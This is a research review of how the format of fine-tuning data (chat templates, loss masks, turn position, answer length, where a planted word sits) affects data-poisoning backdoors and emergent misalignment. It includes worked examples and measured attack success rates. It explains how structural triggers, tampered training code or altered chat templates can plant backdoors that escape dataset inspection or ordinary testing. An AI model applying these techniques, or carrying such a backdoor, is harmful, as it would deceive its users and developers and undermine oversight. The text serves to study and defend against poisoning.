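# Poisoning Language Models through the Format and Structure of Fine-Tuning Data

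## What is a fine-tuning example made of, and how is it poisoned?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller set of example conversations. A company might fine-tune a general model on its own support chats to teach it the company's tone and what to ask a customer first. The examples often come from contractors, volunteers, public collections or other models, and anyone who can add to the set can influence what the model learns. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples.

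Research on poisoning has mostly dealt with content, such as the harmful texts or secret phrases that an attacker inserts. Every training example also has a form, which includes its layout, length, order of turns, speaker roles, system prompt and the markers between messages. Two examples can hold the same information and differ in all of these. Whether such differences can strengthen, hide or weaken a poison is a separate question from what the poison contains. Answering it requires some knowledge of how a conversation in a training file is processed before it reaches the model.

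### From stored record to token sequence

An invented example is a customer's exchange with the support assistant of a kitchenware shop. A system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation, sets the assistant's role: it works for the shop and should keep its answers short. The customer writes that a kettle ordered on Monday has not arrived, and the assistant asks for the order number. After the customer supplies it, the assistant answers that the parcel left the warehouse yesterday and should come on Thursday. The conversation has two turns, each made up of a customer's message and a reply, and five messages counting the system prompt.

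On disk, this is a list in which every entry has a role (system, user or assistant) and a text. A language model works on a single sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special symbols, and it produces text by continuing the sequence. The chat template is the rule that turns the list into this sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from the company that runs the largest site for sharing open models, compares the templates of two models built on the same base. Mistral-7B-Instruct's template puts one marker at the start of each user message and another at its end, while Zephyr-7B's labels each speaker. A model performs far worse when it receives the wrong markers, and even adding the start-of-text symbol twice can hurt the results.

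OpenAI's ChatML, another common template, is very regular. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BadTemplate*, write each of its messages as

$$x = b \oplus r \oplus m \oplus e$$

where *b* is a special token that opens the message, *r* the role, *m* the text and *e* a special token that closes it; the circled plus joins the pieces end to end. Suppose that *b*, *r* and *e* take one token each, and that the five texts of the shop conversation take 14, 16, 12, 8 and 15 tokens. The texts then come to 65 tokens, the markers to 15 and the whole sequence to 80. No token in it states the number of the turn. But as Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, point out, the run of role markers and separators encodes the order of the dialogue anyway. Much of an example's form thus reaches the model through the same channel as the word "kettle".

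Trainers also set a maximum sequence length. In Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a fine-tuning tool, the default is 1,024 tokens, and the tool keeps the start of a longer sequence and discards the rest. The shop conversation fits easily, but a limit of 62 tokens would cut it off just before the second reply. Any conversation over the limit loses its ending in the same way, along with anything planted in the last reply. The tool can also pack several examples into one sequence to save computation, and one of its packing settings cuts examples in the middle. Truncation and packing don't change the stored file, so a person who reads only that file won't see their effects.

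### Which tokens the model learns to predict

During fine-tuning the model predicts each token from the tokens before it. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, adds up how poorly those predictions turned out. A loss mask is the setting that fixes which tokens enter the sum:

$$L = -\sum_{t} w_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position *t*, *p* is the probability that the model gave it, and $w_t$ is 1 if the token counts and 0 if the mask removes it. A masked token adds nothing to the loss, however badly the model predicts it. For the shop conversation, three masks in current use give quite different lessons:

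| Part of the conversation | Tokens | Whole conversation | Assistant's replies only | Last reply only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 14 | counts | masked | masked |
| Customer's first message | 16 | counts | masked | masked |
| First reply | 12 | counts | counts | masked |
| Customer's second message | 8 | counts | masked | masked |
| Second reply | 15 | counts | counts | counts |
| **Text tokens that count** | **65** | **65** | **27** | **15** |

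The table leaves out the 15 markers. Under the whole-conversation mask, 14 of them also count; the first doesn't because nothing precedes it. Under the narrower masks, how many count depends on where the software sets the boundaries of a reply.

The choice of mask can depend on how the data is stored. If a record is a list of messages, the Hugging Face tool computes the loss on the whole sequence by default, and a developer who wants only the assistant's replies must switch that on. If the record is a prompt and a completion, the default counts only the completion. The same conversation yields 79 scored tokens as a list of messages, but about 15 as a prompt and completion when the completion is the final reply. The *Chat Template Description* in the manual for XTuner, another fine-tuning tool, describes one way of handling records with written reasoning, in which the software deletes the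 reasoning from all but the last reply and computes the loss on that reply only. The mask can also change how often a poisoning attack succeeds.

A masked token still enters the model as input. Hao, Yang and Lin (2024) stress in *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* that a chat model receives all the earlier messages and replies along with the newest message at every round. A model that learns to predict only the 15 tokens of the final reply can therefore tie those tokens to anything in the sequence before them, such as a name in the customer's first message, the wording of the system prompt, or the number of role markers.

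### A harmless backdoor and its two rates

Suppose someone alters some of the shop's training conversations so that the first reply is in English but the second is in German, even though the customer writes in English. After fine-tuning, the model greets customers in English and switches to German at its second reply. The altered conversations are called poisoned examples, and the unaltered ones are clean examples. The learned behaviour is a backdoor, meaning that it appears only when a particular condition, called the trigger, is present in the input. This trigger is structural because it is a position in the conversation rather than a particular word.

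An attacker usually has to make the trigger appear while the model is in use. NIST therefore describes backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data. A turn-based trigger relaxes the second requirement, because any customer who keeps talking reaches the second reply without the attacker's help.

A real experiment produced similar German answers with a word as the trigger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on requests to continue a list of numbers. In each poisoned example, the user's name was Michael, and a copy of the model instructed to respond only in German had written the answer. In the clean examples, the user had another name or none, and the ordinary model had written the answer. All the answers were bare lists of numbers, so no training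 example contained a German word. The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model ten everyday questions, sometimes with the name Michael and sometimes with a control. The controls were two names from the clean data, two names that did not appear in training, and no name. With the largest mixture of poisoned and clean examples, 72.0% of the answers to Michael were in German, and none of the answers to the controls were.

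Those two figures are the standard measures of a backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs meeting the attacker's condition on which the model shows the planted behaviour. False activation is the same behaviour on inputs that do not meet the condition. Invented results for the shop's model show how to compute them:

| Position of the reply | Condition met? | Replies tested | Replies in German |
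|---|---|---|---|
| Second | yes | 200 | 184 |
| First | no | 300 | 3 |
| Third | no | 100 | 9 |

The attack success rate is 184/200, or 92%. The false activation rate is (3 + 9)/(300 + 100) = 12/400, or 3%. Lu and colleagues report the "clean rate", the share of non-target turns on which the model behaves normally, which here would be 97%. The 3% combines a 1% rate on first replies, which is all a tester who checked only those would have reported, with a 9% rate on third replies. The model has therefore learned something closer to "not the first reply" than to "the second reply". The false activation rate always depends on which controls the tester picks, and near misses are more informative than inputs that look nothing like the trigger. It also helps to run the same tests on the model before fine-tuning, in case it sometimes answered in German already.

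Neither rate shows whether the model still does its job. A model that replied to every first message with fluent English nonsense would have no false activation. Researchers therefore also measure ordinary performance, in more than one way. Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020), in *BadNL*, a study of backdoors in text classification and translation, count how often the poisoned model agrees with a model trained only on clean data. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, counts correct answers. Khilar's small models learned to name capital cities even when the user suggested a wrong one, and the backdoor made them accept the wrong suggestion whenever a short phrase came first. A working backdoor in these models has a success rate near 1.00 and leaves accuracy on ordinary questions unchanged at about 0.88, so an owner who tested only ordinary questions would not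 notice it.

### What the attacker controls

How far an attacker can make use of form depends on the attacker's position, and published experiments assume quite different ones.

A data contributor controls only the records. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who decides how the trigger enters the examples and what share of the dataset contains it, but who takes no part in the training and need not know the model's design. Such an attacker can write long or short replies, add turns or fill in the system prompt. Whoever runs the training controls the chat template, the length limit and the loss mask, and any of these may make the attack fail. For example, a poison in the second reply is lost if the length limit removes that reply. The experiment by Clarke and colleagues also fits the contributor's position best, although they chose the clean examples too, while a real contributor would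 usually have to accept whatever else was in the dataset.

Lu and colleagues study an attacker who has tampered with the training code, such as an insider, a contractor or a compromised software supplier. During training, the altered code works out the position of each turn and substitutes the attacker's preferred response at the chosen turns. The dataset on disk is unchanged, so inspecting it reveals nothing. In NIST's terms, this is control of source code, not of training data. It also gives the attacker more power than someone who contributes data, because the attacker can directly penalise the planted behaviour at every other turn, while a contributor can only supply examples and hope that the model learns which turns should trigger it.

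An attacker can also put the backdoor in the chat template instead of the model. The template often comes in the same file as the model and, as Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, runs as a program at every request. Someone who redistributes a model with an altered template can therefore plant a backdoor without changing the weights, poisoning the training data or controlling the computers that run the model.

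Results for an attacker in one position do not carry over to an attacker in another. A success rate near 100% for tampered training code is weak evidence that a contributor could match that rate by submitting conversations. An attack through the template shows how a model responds to text in a privileged place, which is relevant to form but is little evidence of what a model learns from fine-tuning.

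### Telling form from meaning

The first triggers were words, and later ones gradually came to rely on structure. *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (2019), which targeted an older type of neural network, inserted one fixed sentence at random places in a text. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, used rare words, reasoning that a common word such as "the" would set off the backdoor on unrelated texts and that later fine-tuning would probably overwrite a backdoor tied to such a word. Because inserted words are easy to spot, researchers in 2021 turned to triggers that insert nothing. *Hidden Killer* used the syntax of a sentence, and Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, used its style, such as that of the Bible or poetry. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes both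 methods as preserving the meaning of the text. Hao and colleagues brought backdoors to multi-turn chat by spreading a trigger over several user messages, so that the planted behaviour appeared only after every part had come up. Those parts were still topics of conversation, whereas the trigger used by Lu and colleagues is the turn number alone.

To test whether form matters in a given case, researchers hold the meaning fixed, change the form and measure the difference. Suppose the shop's data is poisoned with a word trigger, so that the model learns to answer in German when the customer's name is Michael. One dataset keeps the two-turn conversations. The other merges the customer's two messages into one and goes straight to the final reply. If the attack success rate is 92% with the first dataset and 60% with the second, the 32-point gap could equally come from turn structure or from length.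 Merging the messages also deletes the reply that asked for the order number, which held 12 of the 27 reply tokens. To separate the two effects, the datasets must match in how much text the model learns to predict.

Changing the form of a reply without changing its meaning can be hard. Suppose a reply explains that a shop takes back unopened goods within thirty days, and a rewrite gives the same rule as a few lines of code. Both lead to the same decision in nearly every case, but the code has to settle whether the thirtieth day counts, which the sentence left open, and a customer who wanted an explanation now has to read a program. The rewrite is a change of form only to the extent that a reader can recover the same facts and advice from both versions. Chen and colleagues checked this for their own triggers with an automatic similarity score and a survey of human readers. They also warn that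 adding a single letter turns "not" into "knot" and can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Even so, one of their meaning-preserving examples changes "manages" to "will have been managing", which at least changes the tense. Any measurement of whether two versions mean the same thing has some error, and small effects attributed to form are suspect when nobody has made that measurement.

System prompts are hard to classify as form or content for a different reason, which is that they have both a position and a meaning. Moving the same sentence from the system prompt to the customer's message changes only its role and place, so it is a change of form. Wang and colleagues compared the system and user roles using a tampered template, and found that their planted instruction worked better in the system role. They did no training, so the result concerns how finished models treat the two roles. Putting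 a different sentence in the same slot is a change of content. In one experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the system prompt of the poisoned examples asks for the unwanted behaviour, while that of the clean examples only asks for a helpful assistant. A backdoor tied to the first prompt might depend on what the prompt requests, or only on having a distinctive string at the start of the conversation. Using an equally distinctive prompt that doesn't request the behaviour would help to distinguish these possibilities.

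## Does changing only the format of training data change what a model learns?

The most direct test comes from research on emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Later work found that bad advice in plain prose had a much stronger effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, small models trained on three new text datasets gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% in earlier work.

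The new datasets contained bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations. They differed from the insecure code in topic and also in form, since each example was a person asking what to do and getting a few sentences back. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the form explained part of the gap.

### Rewriting advice as code

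Li and colleagues took three datasets, containing odd but harmless aesthetic preferences, bad medical advice and insecure code, and rewrote each in another format while trying to keep its content the same. In the chat version of the aesthetic preferences, a user asks what music the assistant likes, and the assistant says it likes recorder solos played out of tune. In the code version, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite music, and the assistant writes one that returns the same sentence. They also converted the medical advice from chat to code, so a question about whether a new exercise routine affects blood donation became a request for a function that takes the donor's details as inputs. They converted the insecure code from scripts to requests for programming advice.

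The researchers fine-tuned models on both versions and asked each model the eight open-ended questions from the original work by Betley and colleagues. The rate of answers that were both misaligned and coherent dropped across all the models and datasets, by an average of 52.5%.

The average fall of 52.5% is almost certainly relative, although Li and colleagues do not say so. A fall of 52.5 percentage points would require starting rates that averaged at least 52.5%, and one of their models, Olmo-3.1-32B trained on the bad medical advice, had a rate of only 4.48%. A relative fall of 52.5% would lower that model's rate by little more than two points, to about 2.1%, but would lower a rate of 40% by 21 points, to 19%. An average of relative changes gives both cases equal weight, so it can't show how many harmful answers the change of format prevented.

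It is also unclear whether rewriting the insecure code as advice increased or reduced the misalignment it caused. In their introduction, Li and colleagues write that data in the advice format induces more misalignment than data in the code format, which implies an increase. Their caption to the results, however, describes drops from changing advice to code "and vice versa", which implies that rewriting weakened all three datasets. If the introduction is right, advice is the more potent format, but if the caption is right, each dataset is more potent in its original format, and the rewriting itself may have weakened the data, perhaps by making the examples less natural or more alike. The medical and aesthetic results fit either reading, because both datasets started out as conversation.

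### The distance account

Li and colleagues explain the effect of format through the activations of the original model, meaning the lists of numbers that it computes internally as it processes a text. Before any fine-tuning, they ran the model on every prompt in the training set and recorded the activations in a middle layer at the prompt's last token. The average of these is the centre, or centroid, of the training data. They then did the same for each test prompt and measured how far it lay from the centroid:

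$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x_i), \qquad d(q) = 1 - \frac{h(q)\cdot\mu}{\lVert h(q)\rVert\,\lVert\mu\rVert}$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is the activation for training prompt *i*, *N* is the number of training prompts, μ is the centroid and $d(q)$ is the distance of the test prompt *q* from the centroid. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the test prompt's activation and the centroid, so the distance is 0 when they point the same way and grows as the angle widens. Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose a question about what to cook for dinner has the activation (1, 0), a set of advice data has its centroid at (4, 3), and the same data rewritten as code has its centroid at (3, 4). The cosines are 0.8 and 0.6, so the dinner question is at distance 0.2 from the advice and 0.4 from the code.

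The test prompts were 822 real requests to chatbots, chosen because a model could plausibly answer each one harmfully. Another model scored the fine-tuned models' answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by their distance from the training data, grouped them into bins of at most 20 and compared each bin's distance with its average score. They used Spearman's correlation, which is −1 when one ranking is the exact reverse of the other. It averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, so the prompts nearest the training data generally drew the most harmful answers. The correlation was only −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning, which rules out the explanation that the nearby prompts always drew worse answers.

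The correlation of −0.73 somewhat overstates the support for this explanation, because averaging within bins removes much of the variation between individual prompts and the figure comes from the layer where the correlation was strongest. But Li and colleagues found the same pattern across many other layers, and four models trained on insecure code also showed it on an unfiltered set of 2,000 prompts.

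On this account, the format of the training data determines which later questions elicit the behaviour. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's response to the activations that the training prompts produce, which also changes its response to other prompts with similar activations. A request for advice resembles most of what people type into a chatbot, so training on bad advice would affect a wide range of everyday questions. When the same advice is written as a series of functions, the centroid of the training prompts' activations moves towards programming requests and away from those questions.

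Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) independently support the middle step in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*. They trained models to recommend keeping and sharing data in settings where that is good advice, such as scientific research, and the models began to recommend the same for app users' private data. Before fine-tuning, the privacy questions already produced activations similar to those of the research questions, and fine-tuning shifted both in similar directions. Rewording the privacy questions reduced the effect but did not remove it, so shared vocabulary was only part of the cause.

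Li and colleagues also found that format changes the kind of shift that training produces, as well as its reach. For each fine-tuned model, they extracted a "misalignment direction", the average difference in activations associated with misaligned answers. In Qwen2.5-32B, sharing a format made these directions more similar than sharing content did. The directions from medical advice and aesthetic preferences, two unrelated subjects in the same conversational format, had an average cosine similarity of 0.80. The directions from medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code had a similarity of 0.46.

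Distance from the training data does not, however, explain the effects of small changes to the form of a test prompt. When Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of a question, the harmfulness of the answers varied widely, but distance hardly predicted this variation, with correlations between −0.12 and −0.06. Distance was little better at predicting the effects of paraphrases. A direction that they fitted to the harmfulness scores themselves did better, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.75. The centroid distance therefore gives a rough idea of which subjects and kinds of request a behaviour will spread to, but it is a poor guide to how a particular wording will affect the answer.

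### What else changes when advice becomes a function

Turning advice into code can change more than its format. Its length may change, and it usually loses the tone of a personal recommendation. Either change could explain some of the fall in misalignment.

A difference in answer length alone can reverse the conclusion of such an experiment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to restore good behaviour, and the model then resisted the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round misaligned the model again. Li and colleagues do not report matching lengths for their rewritten datasets.

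The rewriting also changed how openly some examples endorsed a mistake. One original script contains a flawed check on web addresses without comment, while the advice version recommends the same check and adds that correcting the flaw would be needless fuss. The advice version therefore exposes the model to an explicit bad attitude as well as bad code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), a study from OpenAI, reports that subtly wrong advice misaligned models slightly more than obviously wrong advice did, partly because models trained on the obvious errors more often gave absurd answers that the scoring excluded. The difference was small enough to suggest that plausibility alone would not halve a misalignment rate, but nobody has measured how plausible the rewritten examples were.

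The same OpenAI researchers noticed that models trained on code tend to answer questions in code, which their scoring did not count as misaligned. A model trained on functions could therefore get a lower misalignment rate because it answered ordinary questions with harmless snippets, even if its prose answers would have been misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns more broadly that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and can reflect a loss of ability rather than a change in behaviour. Reporting how many answers were code in each condition would resolve much of the uncertainty.

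Test prompts also differ in how much freedom they allow. A request for ideas leaves much more room for harmful advice than a request to translate a sentence. Li and colleagues checked whether this freedom explained their correlation. It did not seem to for insecure code, but for the three advice datasets the more open-ended prompts were also closer to the training data, so the two explanations are hard to separate there. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts with more room for a coherent harmful answer drew more such answers after fine-tuning.

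Askin and colleagues also ran an experiment without code. They crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising), trained a model on bad answers from one combination at a time, and tested it on all twelve. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same subject. They got the same result in an artificial language where the "misaligned" answer was an alternative pattern of tokens with no harmful meaning. A task is more than a format, since summaries and advice serve different purposes. Still, these findings make it less likely that the results of Li and colleagues come only from some oddity of code.

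The choice of training examples also affects these rates, perhaps more than format does. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selected 5% of the bad data produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another 5% produced 20%. If rewriting the data dropped or garbled some of the more influential examples, that alone could be mistaken for an effect of format.

### Learned weakly, or learned but not retrieved

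Misalignment might drop after rewriting because the model learned less from the code version, or because it learned just as much but ordinary questions no longer elicit the misalignment. Li and colleagues asked their eight questions only as ordinary chat, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations. If the second is right, the code-trained models would show conditional misalignment, which is emergent misalignment that appears only on prompts resembling the training context.

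Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, isolated the effect of format using harmless facts. They trained small models on the capitals of invented countries in two stages. In the first stage, one model saw a set of facts only as statements, while another saw the same facts in five forms, including questions, dialogues and commands. Both models then learned a new set of capitals from identical statements, so any difference in how well they recalled the new capitals must come from the forms they saw in the first stage.

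| How the request for a new capital begins | Statements only | Five forms |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "I know that the capital of X is" | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Both models had learned the new facts, as the first row shows, but the model trained only on statements could rarely recall them when a colon replaced "is". Four times as much training on the new facts didn't help. Earlier practice with the other forms helped, even when Jang and colleagues paired every country in the first stage with the wrong capital. Average accuracy on the two colon forms was then 68%, compared with 1% without the practice. The model had learned something about form that was largely independent of whether the content was true.

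Jang and colleagues traced the difference to the activation just before the answer. When they replaced that activation in a failing request with the one from a successful request, accuracy rose from 0% to 96%. When they shifted the activation during training but not afterwards, the model could recall the facts through a form that had previously failed. This is stronger evidence than the correlation with distance because they changed the outcome by intervening on the activations. However, the experiments tested small models on facts such as the capital of an invented country, and a disposition to give bad advice may not work the same way.

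### Accidental links in ordinary training data

Researchers chose the formats in all these experiments, but developers who assemble large training sets from many sources also link format to behaviour, usually without noticing. If the programming examples all come from one source and the creative writing from another, any quirk of layout or phrasing in the first source becomes a sign that the user wants code.

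In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would learn to link sentence structure with subject matter. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts from four broad subject areas and gave each area its own sentence structures, worded so neutrally that only the grammar identified the subject. The smallest model completed 93% of the facts when the prompt used the subject's usual structure, but 42% when it used another subject's. The 13-billion-parameter model fell from 94% to 40%. The models still scored 90% or more when key words were replaced with their opposites but the usual structure was kept. They relied on sentence structure so heavily that it sometimes overrode meaning.

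Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, looked for links of this kind in Tülu 3, an open model whose full fine-tuning data, about 940,000 examples, is public. They used one automated tool to find odd behaviour and another to trace it to patterns in the data. Tülu 3 sometimes writes code in response to a question that merely uses elaborate language. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single programming dataset.

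In two other cases, format affected the model's accuracy. In one mathematics dataset, 23% of the problems contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics data, and 65% of its answers use a Python library for algebra, which Tülu 3 cannot run. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX markup to new problems without changing the mathematics, the model used the library 50% more often, made up the library's output and got more answers wrong. In the other case, they laid out 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction tasks, which usually require a one-word answer. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which was trained differently, hardly changed on the same questions, so the new layout had not simply made them harder.

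The match between the data and the model's behavior in these cases could be a coincidence, so Murray and colleagues retrained models on altered data. Tülu 3's training data includes about 250 questions like "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", with answers that correct the false premise. The model had learned to reject true premises in the same format as well, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing these examples reduced the false denials, and so did adding questions in the same format with true premises and straightforward answers. The retrained models still rejected more than 90% of the false premises. The 250 questions belong to a dataset that teaches the model to push back against users. Removing the rest of that dataset, about 11,000 prompts, also reduced false denials, so the link between the format and the denials depended partly on examples that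 didn't share the format.

The most thorough test concerned Tülu 3's habit of ending answers to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 training examples have the two-part layout, and 93% of their answers contain the phrase. Murray and colleagues trained models on different amounts of this data, with the phrase left in or taken out. A model fine-tuned without any examples of the phrase never used it. The other models used it more often when trained on more examples that included it, and less often when trained on more examples that left it out. The content of the problems stayed the same throughout, so the phrase in the training answers must have caused the habit.

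Links of this kind also outlast later training. Tülu 3 went through two more stages after the initial fine-tuning, one based on preferences between answers and one on rewards for correct answers. Some accidental habits grew stronger and others weaker, in no pattern that Murray and colleagues could predict, but in general they persisted. They also persisted in the largest version of the model, which has 405 billion parameters.

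### From accidental links to planted ones

Tülu 3's closing phrase works like a backdoor triggered by the two-part layout, and the model learned it from data alone. A data contributor could in principle create such a link deliberately. The 250 invention questions are under 0.03% of Tülu 3's data, which suggests that few examples are needed, although thousands of other examples of contradicting the user also contributed.

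Neither Li and colleagues nor Murray and colleagues planted a secret trigger. The accidental conditions they found are common features, such as LaTeX or formal vocabulary, which come up all the time in ordinary use, so a developer might notice the problem. An attacker planting a backdoor would want a condition that testers rarely meet. The Tülu 3 experiments don't establish how few examples would teach a rare structural trigger, or what its false activation rate would be.

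An accidental link may also weaken when other text comes before the prompt. Tülu 3 made false denials less often when Murray and colleagues put other exchanges before the question, even when those exchanges showed the model contradicting the user. But Jang and colleagues found that putting 30 tokens of unrelated text before a request did not change which forms worked. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which result would apply to a planted trigger in a long conversation.

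In the rewriting experiment, changing the format changed how much harm appeared on everyday questions. It did not hide the bad advice from a person reading the data, because all of it was visible in both formats. If the distance account is right, an attacker who wanted a behaviour to spread widely would do best with a conversational format. An attacker who wanted it to escape notice might accept a weaker effect on everyday questions, because most tests consist of such questions.

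The rest of the dataset could also weaken the link a contributor is trying to create. Both retraining experiments on Tülu 3 weakened a link by adding examples with the same layout and a normal answer, and a large dataset may already contain many such examples.

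## How do length, position and loss masking change a poison's strength?

A contributor who can add only a few examples to a large dataset needs each one to change the model's behavior a lot. The size of that change depends partly on the example's form and partly on how the training software processes it. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *PoisonForge* across 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

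### Ten poems among a thousand examples

Each training set had 1,000 clean examples from 20 ordinary tasks and 10 poisoned ones. In the main experiments, every poisoned example asked for a poem on a given title, and the answer included a planted word, such as "Guatemala" or "1997", whatever the title was. The request for a poem was the trigger, so any user who wanted a poem could set off the behaviour without knowing a secret phrase. The attack success rate is the share of answers to 500 new poem requests that contain the planted word, and false activation is the same share for 500 requests for unrelated tasks.

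Sun and colleagues tried 16 versions of the poison. The success rate averaged 38.8% across all versions and models, and false activation averaged 0.47%. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by about one percentage point. Model size made almost no difference.

The poison's content strongly affected its success rate. Some versions used one fixed word, and others drew on a category, such as years or male pop singers. After training on seven different years, the models inserted 39 different years on average, and the success rate reached 77.9%. The success rate for singers was 12.7%, because the models mostly repeated the two or three names they had seen. Any effect of form should be judged against differences of this size.

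These experiments cover a narrow range of cases. The poisoned tasks were all creative writing in English, and nearly every run used ten poisoned examples and trained on them six times. The fixed words appeared in capitals in the training answers, which may have made them easier to learn. The original models never used the planted words on the unrelated tasks, but Sun and colleagues give no baseline for poems. One of their fixed words was "birds", which could easily appear in a poem without poisoning.

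### Longer answers and more mentions

Sun and colleagues measured the effect of length by planting one fixed word once in each poisoned answer and setting the answers at 100, 500 or 1,000 words. The success rate averaged 33.7% at 100 words, 26.0% at 500 and 11.4% at 1,000. It fell most for the name "Michael Jackson", from 31.4% in the 100-word answers to 2.4% in the 1,000-word ones. Mentioning the fixed word five times instead of once in the 500-word answers raised the success rate from 26.0% to 57.7%, and five mentions did better with every model and every type of word.

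The lengths are targets that the writing model did not always reach. In a typical 500-word dataset, the ten poisoned examples totaled about 3,000 tokens including prompts, so the average answer was under 300 tokens, less than half the normal token count for 500 words. This may be why the success rate fell less from short to medium answers than from medium to long ones.

Sun and colleagues explain the effect of length as dilution, meaning that the planted word makes up a smaller part of what the model learns to predict. For a word of two tokens, its share of the counted tokens in one example is

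$$s = \frac{2m}{a + p}$$

where *m* is the number of mentions, *a* the number of tokens in the answer and *p* the number of prompt tokens that enter the loss, which is 0 when the mask removes the prompt. At 1.3 tokens per word, 100 words take 130 tokens and 1,000 words take 1,300:

| Tokens that count | One mention | Five mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 130-token answer | 1.5% | 7.7% |
| 1,300-token answer | 0.15% | 0.77% |
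| 130-token answer and 130-token prompt | 0.77% | 3.8% |
| 1,300-token answer and 130-token prompt | 0.14% | 0.70% |

The formula predicts the direction of both results, because a longer answer lowers the share and more mentions raise it. But part of the gain from repetition may come from how answers are scored. An answer counts as a success if the word appears anywhere in it, so a model that has learned to use the word five times can leave it out four times and still succeed.

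The share within one example may also not be the right quantity. Many trainers average the loss over all the counted tokens in a batch, which gives a long answer more total weight than a short one. Suppose the 1,000 clean answers average 50 tokens each. The ten poisoned answers then contribute 20 planted tokens out of 51,300 if they are short, or 20 out of 63,000 if they are long. Lengthening them cuts the planted share of each poisoned example by nine tenths, but cuts the planted share of the whole dataset by less than a fifth. If the share of the whole dataset determines the poison's strength, length should have mattered much less than it did.

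Neither calculation holds in general. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their proportion. Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean examples can strengthen a poison.

In all of these experiments, something other than length activates the poison, and length changes its strength. Length can also activate a poison. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) showed this in *MetaBackdoor* with backdoors that activate depending on the length of the input.

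### Moving the planted word

If dilution explains a poison's strength, so that only the word's share of the answer matters, moving the word within an answer of the same length should have no effect. Sun and colleagues tested this on one model, Qwen-2-7B, with a single mention of the word. They either left the position free or required the word to appear in the first or last fifth of the answer.

| Planted word and target length | Anywhere | First fifth | Last fifth |
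|---|---|---|---|
| "1997", 100 words | 35.1% | 48.6% | 54.0% |
| "1997", 500 words | 4.4% | 53.0% | 35.4% |
| "1997", 1,000 words | 13.2% | 45.6% | 32.2% |
| "Guatemala", 100 words | 35.3% | 39.8% | 36.0% |
| "Guatemala", 500 words | 16.9% | 34.0% | 26.2% |
| "Guatemala", 1,000 words | 15.4% | 55.6% | 43.8% |

In the 1,000-word answers, moving "1997" into the first fifth of the text raised the success rate from 13.2% to 45.6%, although its share of the tokens stayed at about 0.15%. The gain for "Guatemala" was larger. The task and the target length also stayed the same, so the difficulty of writing a long poem cannot explain the difference.

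The results in the first-fifth column fit simple dilution even less well. With the word near the start, "1997" worked about as well in long answers as in short ones, and "Guatemala" worked best in the longest answers, where its share of the text was a tenth of its share in the shortest. Even with free placement, "1997" had a lower success rate at 500 words than at 1,000. The success rate declines steadily with length when averaged over 12 models and four words, but not in every individual case.

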